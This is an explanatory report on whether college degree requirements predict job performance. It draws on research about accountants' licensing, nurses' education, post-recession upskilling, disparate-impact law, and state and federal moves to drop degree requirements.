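About half of the employers in Fuller and Raman's survey reported no difference in productivity between recent graduates and experienced non-graduates, but this was only their opinion. A manager would have trouble seeing an advantage as small as the research on validity suggests. With a correlation of .10, a graduate picked at random would outperform a non-graduate picked at random about 56 times in 100, a difference too small to notice in a team of ten. Managers who report no difference may therefore be describing accurately what they saw, even if a small difference exists. One partner in the survey, Grads of Life, exists to persuade employers to hire young people who are out of school and out of work, an interest the study discloses.

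Ratings of named individuals are better evidence than general impressions. Stark, Poppler and Murnane (2011), in *Looking for Evidence of Human Capital (Or the Lack Thereof)*, asked supervisors at 17 employers in a Midwestern US city to rate 129 managers, 80 of whom had a bachelor's degree. After adjusting for age, time in the job, professional certificates and postgraduate degrees, they found that the graduates scored a little over a third of a standard deviation higher on core managerial work. The graduates also scored about half a standard deviation higher on what psychologists call citizenship, which includes helping colleagues and following rules when nobody is watching.

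That is a larger advantage than .10 implies. But having a degree explained only about 4% of the differences in core performance, and the advantage appeared mostly among men. The number of professional certificates a manager held was more closely related to performance than the degree was. Stark and colleagues doubted that the difference justified paying graduates 20 to 40% more. Their measure of core performance was partly hypothetical, because supervisors judged how the manager would handle imagined tasks compared with colleagues. A supervisor who thinks highly of degrees might well imagine a graduate doing better.

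### A fifth year of college for accountants

A change in the rules for American accountants allows a comparison that doesn't depend on managers' opinions. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit the accounts of a public company. For a CPA licence, states used to require 120 credit hours of college, which usually take four years. Starting with Florida in 1983, they raised this to 150 hours, which usually take five. Supporters said that the extra year would attract better people and improve audits.

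States adopted the rule at different times, so Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used difference-in-differences to compare universities in states that had adopted it with universities in states that hadn't. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam takers by about 15%. The decline included both weak and strong candidates. The number who failed all four parts of the exam at one sitting fell by 14% and the number who passed all four fell by 10%, and the difference between these two declines could be due to chance.

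The requirement for an extra year of study seems to have kept out able people too, although in Spence's model a higher requirement should keep out mainly less able people. Barrios suggests that the extra year was expensive for able candidates because they gave up a year of good pay in another career.

Barrios then used the online résumés of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states to see whether those who qualified under the rule did better. He compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those with the extra year were promoted no faster, took as long to become partners, and stayed about as long with their firms and in public accounting. The job descriptions on their résumés were no better written. Accountants with a master's degree were promoted faster, which suggests that the résumés could reveal a real difference. However, Barrios planned the sample to detect changes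 of 10 to 25%, so he could have missed a smaller improvement.

One reason for the result may be that most states didn't require more accounting or business courses. Candidates could make up the hours with a second major or with separate courses that didn't lead to a qualification.

Lowering the requirement seems to increase the number of candidates. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry* reports about 25% more first-time candidates where states cut the requirement to 120 hours, with no change in exam scores or pass rates. If the fifth year had mainly kept out weak candidates, pass rates should have fallen when states dropped it.

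States have since moved away from the 150-hour rule, though most have not repealed it. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes a third route to a license, which the state boards' association and the accountants' professional body added to their model law in 2025. It requires a bachelor's degree in accounting, two years of experience and the exam. The older routes, which require more education but only one year of experience, remain open. CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* counts about 43 states that have passed such laws or changed their rules, and *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) reports that only a few had yet to act by June 2026.

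The new route replaces a year of college with a year of work. Accountants can complete that year in a paid job, after a firm has hired them, whereas an experience requirement in a job advertisement must be met before hiring. Because all the routes still include a bachelor's degree, the evidence counts against requiring a fifth year of college but doesn't show whether accountants need the first four.

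### Nurses' degrees and patients' deaths

The strongest evidence in favour of a degree comes from hospitals. American registered nurses can qualify with a two-year degree, a hospital diploma or a bachelor's degree, and they all take the same licensing exam. In 2003, Linda Aiken and colleagues reported on about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. When the share of a hospital's nurses with a bachelor's degree was 10 percentage points higher, a patient's odds of dying within 30 days were about 5% lower. With the overall death rate at about 20 per 1,000 patients, a hospital where 60% of nurses had the degree would have roughly four fewer deaths per 1,000 than one where 20% did. Nurses' average years of experience made no difference to the odds of death.

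Aiken and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, the number of patients per nurse, and each hospital's size, technology and teaching role. But graduates may prefer well-run hospitals, which would have fewer deaths anyway. A 2013 follow-up by Ann Kutney-Lee, Douglas Sloane and Aiken partly met this objection by looking at changes within 134 Pennsylvania hospitals between 1999 and 2006. Deaths fell more where the share of graduate nurses had risen more, by about two per 1,000 patients for each 10 percentage points. Fixed differences between hospitals can't explain this result, but a hospital that was improving in other ways might also have hired more graduates.

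The finding also seems to hold outside Pennsylvania. In 2014, Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 hospitals across nine European countries, with the odds of death about 7% lower for every 10-point increase in the percentage of nurses with bachelor's degrees. None of these studies is an experiment, and none compares individual nurses. Still, they measure patient deaths, which matter more than a supervisor's rating, and they make it hard to argue that degrees never improve performance.

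### Where a requirement excludes without improving performance

Nurses with a bachelor's degree have studied nursing for longer, whereas many candidates met the 150-hour rule with courses that had little to do with accounting. The relevance of the education probably matters more than its length. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and Krivacek, 2024) found validities in the .30s and .40s for grades in courses closely related to the job, about as good as a work-sample test. Grades aren't the same as having a degree, but the result suggests that an employer learns much more from relevant study than from years of study in general.

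The claim that degree requirements exclude people without improving performance is therefore most convincing for jobs where employers accept a degree in any subject and people learn the work within a few months, such as receptionist, claims clerk and many office supervisor jobs. The research suggests that graduates have at most a small advantage in these jobs, and that employers could find more of the good applicants with an hour's test than by requiring a degree. On present evidence, the claim also holds for the accountants' fifth year of study. It is least convincing in nursing, and probably in engineering, where courses teach the work itself and mistakes can kill people.

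Trainee managers and junior analysts are harder to judge. Their employers often accept a degree in any subject, but they can't test beginners on a realistic sample of the work. Output also varies more between workers in these jobs. Schmidt and Hunter put its standard deviation at 48% of the average in professional and managerial jobs, compared with 19% in unskilled ones, so selecting people on an equally weak correlation raises output by more than twice as much. A bank with 200 applicants for each trainee post may gain by requiring a degree, even though it rejects many people who would have done well, and it has little reason to reconsider because it can fill its posts without them.

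## Why requirements rise: changing work, plentiful applicants or legal caution

Employers give more than one reason for requiring degrees they didn't require before. The first version of *Upskilling*, by Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, cites a 2013 survey of 2,200 employers by the job site CareerBuilder. 58% said the state of the labour market had let them hire graduates for work that high-school leavers used to do, and 55% said the skills their jobs needed had changed. Critics of American discrimination law offer a third explanation, that employers turned to degrees because courts had made hiring tests risky.

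The years after a recession help to separate these explanations, because they predict different things:

| Explanation | Where requirements rise most | What happens when unemployment falls | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work has changed | Firms that reorganise or buy new technology | Requirements stay high | Investment and pay rise too |
| Applicants are plentiful | Places and occupations with many job seekers | Requirements fall back | Nothing about the work |
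| Employers fear lawsuits over tests | Employers that the law covers | Nothing, unless the law changes | Employers test less |

If requirements rise because applicants are plentiful, employers may have wanted graduates all along and started to require a degree only when enough graduates were applying.

### Requirements in hard-hit cities

Hershbein and Kahn found that requirements rose more in metropolitan areas where the recession was worse, which fits both of the first two explanations. They could not simply rank cities by the jobs they lost, because a city may lose jobs when its employers start to want different skills. They instead predicted each city's losses from the industries it had before the recession:

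shock = sum over all industries of (share of local jobs × change in national growth rate, 2006 to 2009)

Suppose national employment growth in construction went from +3% to −15%, a change of −18 points, and growth in every other industry stayed the same. A city with 20% of its jobs in construction has a shock of −3.6 points, and a city with 5% has a shock of −0.9. Local employers' decisions about skills do not enter the calculation. Hershbein and Kahn compared a city hit harder than 90% of the others with one hit harder than only 10%. In the actual data, the shocks in two such cities differed by about 2.6 points. Detroit and Pittsburgh are roughly such a pair.

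By 2010, the share of advertisements with any education requirement had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit city. In 2015, when unemployment in the two kinds of city had converged again, 4.1 points of that difference remained. The share requiring experience rose by an extra 5.0 points, and 85% of that difference remained. Demands for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as problem solving rose by about 2 points more and also stayed higher. These increases were just as large within occupations, so the mix of occupations explains none of them.

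These figures cover any education requirement, including a high-school diploma. Less skilled jobs became more likely to require a diploma and more skilled ones a degree, so the 5.4 points is not an estimate for degrees alone. It also isn't a share of the national rise, because Hershbein and Kahn removed changes common to all cities in the same year, such as the move of more advertisements online.

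Hershbein and Kahn found that 60 to 70% of a firm's increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010 remained in 2015, after unemployment had fallen. The work may have changed, or employers may have left old demands in their advertisements out of habit. The study's data on investment are better evidence that the work changed. Employers in hard-hit cities bought more personal computers per worker than those elsewhere, though the estimated difference of 1.5 computers per worker is implausibly large and shrinks without the extreme cases. Hershbein and Kahn also linked advertisements to individual firms' records and found that, in hard-hit cities, the firms that invested most raised their requirements by roughly 30 to 50% more than those that invested least.

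Habit alone would not easily explain this link between investment and requirements. But the link also means that firms that invested little raised their requirements considerably, so new technology can explain only part of the increase.

The pattern across occupations also suggests that the work itself changed. Requirements rose most in routine office and sales jobs, where a salesperson who once relied on personal contacts might now have to analyse customer data. Hershbein and Kahn also found that wages in these jobs grew relative to other jobs. Employers merely taking advantage of plentiful applicants would have had no reason to pay more. In routine factory jobs, by contrast, education requirements rose briefly and then fell back, while employment stayed down. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession pushed firms to reorganise sooner than they otherwise would have, replacing some routine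 workers and asking more of others.

### The value of waiting for a graduate

The explanation based on plentiful applicants has its own logic, which the 2016 draft of *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) sets out in a short model. An employer prefers a skilled worker but can always find a less skilled one. It must decide whether to hold out for the skilled worker while the post stays empty. If applications arrive at random, the chance that at least one skilled person applies in a given period is:

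chance = 1 − e^(−γL/V)

Here L is the number of applicants, V is the number of vacancies, and γ is the share of applicants who are skilled. Suppose 5% are skilled. With 20 applicants per vacancy, an employer gets one skilled applicant on average and has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With 40 applicants per vacancy, that chance rises to 86%. Employers who hold out for a skilled applicant are then less likely to end up without one, so more of them hold out, even though the job and the share of skilled applicants haven't changed. Graduates also become relatively cheaper to hire when unemployment rises, because the extra pay that newly hired graduates receive shrinks.

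Modestino and colleagues tested this on about 67 million job advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012, comparing the same detailed occupation across states. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point more than in other states, the share of advertisements asking for a bachelor's degree rose by about 0.6 points more, and the share asking for four or more years of experience rose by about 0.8 points more. The effect was larger in occupations where people stayed longer and took longer to train, as the model predicts, because a better recruit is worth more there.

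Part of this effect could have come from a change in which firms were hiring. If a recession closes the cheap coffee shops but not a chain that asks its baristas for degrees, a larger share of barista jobs will require a degree even though no employer has changed its requirements. Modestino and colleagues therefore compared advertisements by the same firm for the same job title. A one-point rise in unemployment still raised the likelihood of a degree requirement, but only by 0.17 points. A long-running survey of employers in Minnesota gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to online advertisements.

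### Soldiers coming home

Unemployment rises for reasons that may also change what firms need, so Modestino and colleagues looked for an increase in job seekers unrelated to the economy. As American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan, 200,000 to 300,000 additional veterans entered the labour force each year from 2009 to 2012. Military and political considerations determined the timing. Veterans also tend to enter particular occupations, such as policing, aircraft maintenance and logistics, and some states received many more than others.

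If plentiful applicants raise requirements, employers should have asked for more in the states and occupations that veterans were entering. Modestino and colleagues estimated the number of new veterans in each occupation in each state. Because veterans might move for good jobs, one version of the test assigned them to their state of birth. An influx one standard deviation larger raised the share of advertisements asking for a degree by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and the share asking for at least four years of experience by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Requirements for logisticians, for instance, rose a lot, while those for dental hygienists, few of whom are veterans, did not.

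This is good evidence that an increase in applicants can lead employers to raise requirements. These veterans were about as likely as other Americans to hold a bachelor's degree, so employers were not just adjusting to a better-educated group. The main doubt is whether the end of the wars also changed the work in these occupations. Firms that supplied the army employ many logisticians and aircraft mechanics, and may have reorganised when military orders fell.

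The published version, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), used 36.2 million advertisements. It attributes 18 to 25% of the increase in skill requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the growth in unemployed workers, down from 30% or more in the draft. If the published proportion applies to the national rise in degree requirements of a little over 10 points, plentiful applicants account for roughly 2 to 2.5 of those points. The study leaves at least three-quarters of the increase unexplained, so it doesn't prove, as the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg claims, that there was never a real skills gap and that businesses simply exploited high unemployment. Nor is the rest necessarily due to technology, since some of it may come from changes in which employers advertised online and how much they wrote.

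### When the queue got shorter

If employers raised requirements because applicants were plentiful, they should have lowered them when workers became scarce. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) tests this by comparing counties, using 82.5 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2014. For each percentage point that a county's unemployment rate fell, the share of advertisements requiring a degree fell by about 0.28 percentage points and the share requiring five or more years of experience fell by about 0.23. Individual firms lowered their requirements by about as much for the same job title in the same county.

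Modestino and colleagues used the boom in fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale, as an outside shock. Gas companies drew workers away from nearby farms, sawmills and factories. Those businesses sell mostly to customers elsewhere and don't use the technology, so the boom affected them mainly by making workers harder to find. These employers asked for less education and experience. The estimated effect was about 0.1 points for each point of unemployment, smaller than in the main comparison.

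By these county estimates, higher unemployment raised degree requirements within occupations by 1.0 point between 2007 and 2010, and the recovery lowered them by 0.91 points by 2014. The recovery reversed nearly all of the rise due to unemployment, but only about a fifth of the total rise.

### Two findings about different parts of the rise

Hershbein and Kahn object that Modestino and colleagues' case for employers' opportunism relies heavily on a temporary dip in 2012. In Hershbein and Kahn's own estimates, the extra rise in education requirements within occupations in hard-hit cities fell from 5.3 points in 2010 to 2.4 in 2012, then returned to 4.9 in 2015. The objection has some force against the work on upskilling, whose data stop in 2012. It is less convincing against *Downskilling*, where most of the fall in requirements came between 2012 and 2014.

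The estimates conflict less than the interpretations do. Even if employers reversed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the rise as unemployment fell, most of it could still have persisted, which is what Hershbein and Kahn report. The two teams also measured different things. Modestino and colleagues counted advertisements asking for a bachelor's degree and related them to current unemployment, while Hershbein and Kahn counted those with any education requirement and related them to a shock that was already over.

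A later study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, *No Longer Qualified?*, suggests that the two explanations apply to different jobs. It covers 159 million job advertisements up to 2017 and counts an occupation as upskilled if the share of advertisements requiring a degree rose by at least 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2010. The rise mostly lasted in high-skill occupations but was temporary in middle-skill ones, where the share later fell by more than 2.5 points. Low-skill occupations had no such rise.

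This appears to conflict with Hershbein and Kahn's finding that requirements rose most in routine office work, much of which is middle-skill. Their measure includes high-school diplomas and their data end two years earlier, which may explain some of the difference. For degrees in particular, the Boston result makes it more likely that employers of clerks and office supervisors were taking advantage of a weak job market, and that employers of engineers and analysts had changed what they needed. Figures from Indeed Hiring Lab are also consistent with employers relaxing requirements when workers are scarce. The share of American job advertisements that named no education level rose from 48% in 2019 to 52% at the beginning of 2024, a period in which many employers struggled to recruit.

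### What the Supreme Court decided in Griggs

The legal explanation starts with the Duke Power Company, which until 1965 employed black workers at its North Carolina power station only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company had required a high-school diploma for the better-paid departments since 1955, and it added two aptitude tests on the day the employment section of the Civil Rights Act took effect. At the time, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White workers without diplomas who had joined the better-paid departments before the 1955 rule were still doing their jobs well.

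Thirteen black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for them in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. It held that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate. If a requirement excluded black applicants at a higher rate, the employer had to show that it was related to job performance, and Duke Power had not shown this for either the diploma or the tests. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Congress wrote the principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

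One common argument, which Wood attributes to critics of higher education, is that the ruling pushed employers towards degrees. They say large employers dare not test applicants' mental ability, while colleges can freely use the SAT and similar tests to choose students. An employer that hires graduates therefore benefits from the college's testing without the legal risk. In this account, the degree's value as a signal comes partly from the law.

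However, *Griggs* struck down an education requirement along with the tests, and federal guidelines from 1978 explicitly cover education and experience requirements. They generally treat a requirement as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. About 42% of white American adults and 28% of black adults had a bachelor's degree in 2022, according to the Census Bureau. If applicants resembled the population, the ratio for a degree requirement would be 28 ÷ 42, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

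Still, a degree requirement may be safer for the employer. Schmidt and Hunter's successors report an average gap of 0.8 of a standard deviation between white and black scores on mental-ability tests. With that gap, a pass mark at the white average would admit 50% of white applicants and about 21% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.42, which is well below the ratio for degrees. A test also leaves a record of everyone who failed it, while people without degrees may never apply. Courts have also been more lenient about degree requirements in some skilled jobs. In 1972, a federal appeals court let United Airlines keep one for pilots, partly because mistakes could kill passengers. An employer may still use a test with a disparate impact if it can show that the test relates to the job, but gathering that evidence costs money.

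The timing fits the argument poorly. The surveys Collins cited suggest that degree requirements for managers had already risen steeply by 1967, four years before the ruling. The graduate wage premium then dipped in the 1970s, when it should have risen if employers were replacing tests with degree requirements. That evidence is weaker, because the number of graduates was also growing fast. A better test would compare firms just above and just below 15 employees, the size at which the federal law starts to apply. If fear of lawsuits drives degree requirements, the firms above the threshold should require degrees more often and test less.

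Whatever its effect in the 1970s, *Griggs* can't by itself explain why requirements jumped between 2007 and 2010, or why they jumped more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh, because both cities were under the same federal law throughout. But it could have influenced how employers chose to screen applicants. A manager with 300 applications needs some way to narrow them down, and asking for a degree is cheaper than proving that a test is valid.

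### The 2025 executive order

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, fear of lawsuits had made it hard for businesses to use job-related evaluations when recruiting, a claim similar to the argument about *Griggs*. Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and ordered a review of pending ones. He also asked the attorney general and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment law, to issue guidance on promoting equal access to jobs whether or not an applicant has a college education, "where appropriate".

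In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. But applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order can't repeal. Several states have similar laws, and a later administration could resume enforcement. A cautious employer therefore has only a little more freedom to test applicants than before.

The order may help people without degrees by encouraging employers to replace degree requirements with tests. But disparate-impact law was also a way to challenge unnecessary degree requirements, as workers at Duke Power had challenged the diploma rule, and federal officials are now much less likely to bring such a case. Applicants cannot enforce guidance that promotes access. If legal caution had been a major cause of degree requirements, they should decline after April 2025. Indeed's adjusted share was still rising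 slightly that November, though employers may need longer to change how they hire, and many may not expect the policy to last.

### When beginners can't find work

These studies allow a rough estimate of how much a weak market for juniors would raise degree requirements. Suppose unemployment rises by 2 percentage points among the people who compete for junior jobs. The county estimate, 0.28 points for each point of unemployment, implies that the share of advertisements requiring a degree would rise by about half a point. The state estimate, 0.6, implies 1.2 points. Employers might raise requirements that much even if AI had changed nothing about the work. The estimates come from a deep recession and from unemployment among all workers, so they could be inaccurate for beginners today. But the recent national increase that Indeed reported, a tenth of a point, is small enough that plentiful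 applicants could explain all of it.

The same caution applies to experience requirements. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) reports that these rose within software job titles. A rise within the same title can't be explained by a change in the mix of jobs, but it could also reflect employers becoming choosier, which Modestino and colleagues found within firms' job titles after 2007.

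To attribute rising requirements to changed work, researchers would need to find that requirements rose more in occupations where AI does more of the junior tasks than in others with as many applicants per vacancy. They should also find that employers pay new recruits more, as they did in the routine office jobs Hershbein and Kahn studied, and that the requirements remain when hiring picks up. Checking whether they remain takes years, which is one reason *Downskilling* warned against designing training programmes around short-run changes in job advertisements.

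AI could also raise requirements by making applicants plentiful. If banks and software firms use AI to hire fewer trainees, the graduates they would have hired will apply elsewhere, perhaps to an insurer or a town council that hardly uses AI. Those employers can then ask for a degree, or two years of experience, for work that has not changed. AI would then be the cause of a requirement that excludes people who could have done the job.

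## Who is shut out, and what happens when the requirement is dropped

Half of American workers aged 25 and over finished high school but don't have a bachelor's degree. Opportunity@Work's *Reach for the STARs* counted 76.1 million of them in 2026, in a workforce of 151.9 million. The share varies a good deal between groups, so a degree requirement excludes some groups more than others.

| Group | Share who are STARs |
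|---|---|
| Black workers | 61% |
| Hispanic workers | 53% |
| White workers | 50% |
| Asian workers | 27% |
| Veterans | 60% |
| Rural workers | 64% |
| Urban and suburban workers | 47% |

A degree requirement excludes more people than this, because the count of STARs includes only people with a high-school diploma. Hispanic workers are more likely than others not to have finished high school, so the 53% figure understates their exclusion in particular. The count also leaves out people under 25, who submit many of the applications for entry-level jobs.

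Not everyone without a degree has missed out on a job for lack of one. Many STARs do work that has never required a degree, and some couldn't do or wouldn't want a job that requires one. It is harder to say how many could do better-paid work than they do now.

### Jobs that use similar skills

The best-known estimate comes from Blair, Castagnino and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for STARs*. They used O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor that rates the importance of 35 skills in each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. They calculated how far apart two occupations are by comparing their ratings:

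distance = √(sum over all skills of (rating in job A − rating in job B)²)

In an invented example with only three skills, a shop job is rated 4 for speaking, 4 for service and 1 for programming, and an office job is rated 4, 3 and 2. The distance between them is √(0 + 1 + 1), or about 1.4.

For each worker, Blair and colleagues looked for a better-paid occupation that met three other conditions:

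- Its distance from the worker's present occupation was less than 2.5, as in about 70% of the job changes that Americans actually make.
- At least 10% of the people in it had no college degree.
- A national survey had recorded someone making the same move in the previous four years.

The study also sorted occupations into three wage bands: below the state's median wage, between the median and twice the median, and above that. Of the 68 million STARs in the study, 5.2 million were already in the top band. Another 30 million, called "Rising STARs", could move to an occupation in a higher band and earn about $11 an hour more on average. The remaining 33 million could move to better-paid work only within their present band.

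Most of the 30 million, about 18.8 million, were in the bottom pay band and could reach the middle one. Only 1.4 million could go from the bottom to the top. White workers made up more than three-quarters of the STARs already in the top band, but less than 60% of those in the bottom band. STARs were more than 65% of the working population in Mississippi, West Virginia and Wyoming, and half or less in California, New York and Massachusetts.

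In its 2026 count, Opportunity@Work found 33 million Rising STARs. This figure can't be compared with the earlier total to measure growth, because a Rising STAR is now defined as someone with at least three routes to better-paid work.

Some of the moves the method suggests are hard to believe. In California, it matched statistical assistants, who earned $17.61 an hour, with financial analysts, who earned $73.40, although 89% of the analysts had a degree. In New York, it matched childcare workers, who earned $10.29 an hour, with bartenders, who earned $38.13. The bartenders' wage probably comes from a handful of people, since the study calculated wages separately for each occupation, state and age group.

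The 30 million figure is also not a count of vacancies. If millions of people applied for the same better-paid jobs, most would not get one, and some of those who did would displace graduates. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this displacement.

AI could close some of these routes. Opportunity@Work notes that cashiers already use eight of the ten most important skills of customer service representatives, who earn more and can go on to other jobs. If AI does much of customer service, cashiers lose that next step, whether or not employers ask for a degree.

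### Does similar work mean similar ability?

The method assumes that workers have the skills O*NET lists for their occupation. A statistical assistant who struggles with the job therefore gets the same skill ratings as one who excels at it. Chicago Policy Review's *Is a Skill Signaling Gap Worsening Economic Inequality?* objects that job descriptions may be a poor guide to what workers can do.

The distance formula can also count two jobs as similar when they differ greatly in one skill. Two jobs that differ by 0.4 on each of the 35 skills are 2.37 apart, and two jobs that differ by 2.4 in mathematics and match on everything else are 2.4 apart. Both pairs pass the test, but a worker could probably make up the small differences in the first pair more easily than the large one in the second.

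Van Iddekinge and colleagues found only a weak link between relevant work experience and performance in a new job, so even workers who have done a relevant job before may not do well in the next one.

Blair, Debroy and Heck (2021), in *Skills, Degrees and Labor Market Inequality*, studied the moves workers actually make between occupations. Workers of all kinds moved less often between occupations that need different skills. But when a better-paid job demanded more skill than the worker's current one, the difference held STARs back more than it did graduates. The gap was no smaller in places with low unemployment, where employers had more reason to take a chance on people.

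To measure the gap, Blair, Debroy and Heck estimated how much the flow of workers between two occupations falls when the distance between them grows by 1%. The fall was 0.58 percentage points larger for STARs than for graduates when the move was to higher pay, and 0.51 points smaller when it was to lower pay. So graduates more often get unfamiliar jobs that pay more, while STARs more readily end up in unfamiliar jobs that pay less.

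This could happen because employers underrate STARs or because graduates in the same occupation are more able on average. Blair, Debroy and Heck favour the first explanation. They found no significant difference between people with no college, some college and a two-year degree, but a clear change at the bachelor's degree. They argue that if college taught the skills, the difference should grow gradually with more education. If the degree were a signal of ability, they say, the change should come when people get into college. They conclude that employers value the degree for its own sake.

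That rules out only one kind of signal, because a degree could also signal the persistence needed to finish it. The study also left out each of the 35 skills in turn to test whether a missing skill could explain the result, and the estimate barely changed. But O*NET rates occupations rather than individual workers, so this check can't detect a difference in ability between a graduate and a non-graduate in the same job. The current abstract makes a more modest claim, that differences in human capital alone do not explain the inequality.

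Employers therefore have good reason to test many of the 30 million, but the estimate doesn't show that all of them could do the better-paid job.

### Filters that add up

Software rejects many of these people's applications before they can take a test. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) is about people whom ordinary hiring practices exclude. The United States has 27 million of them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021). They are not the same group as the STARs, since software can also reject a graduate who took two years off to look after a parent.

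In WorkingNation's *AI-powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent, creating hidden workers*, Fuller explains that separate filters combine to exclude people who are 80 or 90% of the way to being qualified, before any human has looked at them. Suppose an employer sets five filters: a degree, three years of experience, a particular job title, a particular software package and no gaps in employment. If each one passes 80% of the applicants who could do the job, and the filters work independently, the share who pass all five is:

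0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

No single filter looks harsh, but together they reject two-thirds of the suitable applicants. The true loss would be smaller because real filters overlap. Someone without the right job title, for instance, often lacks the experience too. Dropping the degree requirement may achieve little by itself, because the other four filters remain. In this example, it raises the share who pass only from 33% to 41%.

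### What 25 states did

State governments have made the most systematic attempt to drop degree requirements. Maryland's governor ordered the change for thousands of state jobs in March 2022, and by November 2024 another 24 states had made similar commitments. Of the 25 states, 13 had Republican governors and 12 had Democratic governors.

The states had a practical reason to drop degree requirements, because they were getting few applicants. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that applications per public-sector job fell by 74% between 2016 and 2022, and that half of the jobs attracted ten applicants or fewer. A degree requirement hurts an employer with so few applicants far more than it hurts a bank with 200 for each post.

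Heck and colleagues then estimated the commitments' effect on job advertisements with difference-in-differences, using more than 1.4 million advertisements that the 25 state governments published between 2015 and 2024. Because the states committed at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had committed with changes in states that had not yet done so. Each year of exposure to a commitment lowered the share of advertisements requiring a degree by an estimated 2.5 percentage points. The estimate rises to about 3 points after adjusting for the mix of occupations. This adjustment keeps a change in the jobs advertised, such as more openings for prison guards, from being mistaken for a change in policy.

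The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 4.8 points a year. It also depends on the timing of each state's commitment being random, which seems doubtful. States with the worst shortages of applicants may have acted first, and they would have had reason to relax their requirements even if they had announced nothing.

A simpler comparison covers the 12 months before and after the commitment in 18 states, for occupations that pay reasonably well and employ both graduates and non-graduates. The share of advertisements open to STARs rose 4.3 percentage points, from 63.3% to 67.6%, although the paper gives the rise as 3.3 points. The share rose from 47% to 77% for software developers and from 38% to 51% for financial analysts. The overall rise amounts to about 3,950 more open advertisements out of 92,000. Heck and colleagues had suggested that the commitments could eventually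 open opportunities to more than 540,000 STARs.

None of this shows whom the states hired. The study counts an advertisement as open to STARs if it doesn't mention education, so a state can improve its result by deleting one line, even if the manager screens applicants exactly as before. Three of the four researchers worked for Opportunity@Work, which had helped some states carry out these policies.

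Colorado funded the move away from degree requirements and trained its staff. Managers there replaced degrees with job titles and signs of experience, such as years in the field. By July 2024, 48% of the state's job descriptions reflected this change, up from 31% a year earlier.

Connecticut's history also suggests that a formal rule can have limited effect. The state removed preferences for graduates in the 1980s, yet in 2024 it passed another law to remove degree requirements. Only four of the 25 states set aside money for the change.

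### The federal law

The federal government has also limited education requirements in its own hiring. An older law bars agencies from setting minimum education requirements for civil-service jobs, except for scientific, technical and professional posts that need them. In 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to rely less on education in assessing applicants. Congress wrote much of that approach into the Chance to Compete Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024.

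The act mainly directs agencies towards tests of job-related skills and away from questionnaires in which applicants rate themselves. This addresses a weakness in many of the state policies, because managers who can no longer use a degree need another way to choose. In a May 2025 plan, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies to adopt such tests and drop unnecessary degree requirements. But the government had frozen most civilian hiring that January and cut its workforce during the year, so agencies had far fewer posts to fill under the new rules.

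### From advertisements to hires

Sigelman and colleagues provide the best evidence on whom employers hire after they drop a degree requirement. They used 316 million job advertisements to identify about 770,000 roles at large firms, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. Between 2014 and 2023, firms dropped a degree requirement from about 27,000 of these roles. For 11,300 of those, the researchers used online career histories to see whom the firm had hired before and after the change. They compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms.

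The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Sigelman and colleagues then estimated the effect on the whole country, using their figure of 3.6% for the share of roles that had dropped the requirement:

- 3.6% of roles × 3.5 points = 0.126 points of all hires
- 0.126% of 77 million hires a year = about 97,000 people
- 77 million ÷ 97,000 = 1 hire in 794

The study reports that 97,000 people benefited, but it also gives the overall change as 0.14 points and says that "not even 1 in 700" hires benefited. A change of 0.14 points would be 1 hire in 714, or about 108,000 people. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the largest numbers that round to 3.6 and 3.5 give only 0.13 points. The study doesn't explain where 0.14 comes from. The "not even 1 in 700" claim is still correct, since 97,000 people would be about 1 in 794 hires.

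The headline figure does understate the effect of dropping a requirement, because the 77 million hires include cashiers, cooks and everyone else whose job never required a degree. The total is low mainly because few firms changed anything. About 42% of the roles, or some 323,000, originally required a bachelor's degree, and firms dropped the requirement from only 8% of those. If they had dropped it from all of them with the same result, about 1.1 million more people without degrees would have been hired each year. Like the original estimate, this assumes that small employers behave like large ones and that each role accounts for the same number of hires.

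Surveys of employers make the change look larger. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* cites a 2026 survey of 2,000 US employers in which 23% said they had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years and another 20% said they were doing so. But an employer with 50 roles would count among the 23% even if it had removed the requirement from only one.

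### Why the change was so small

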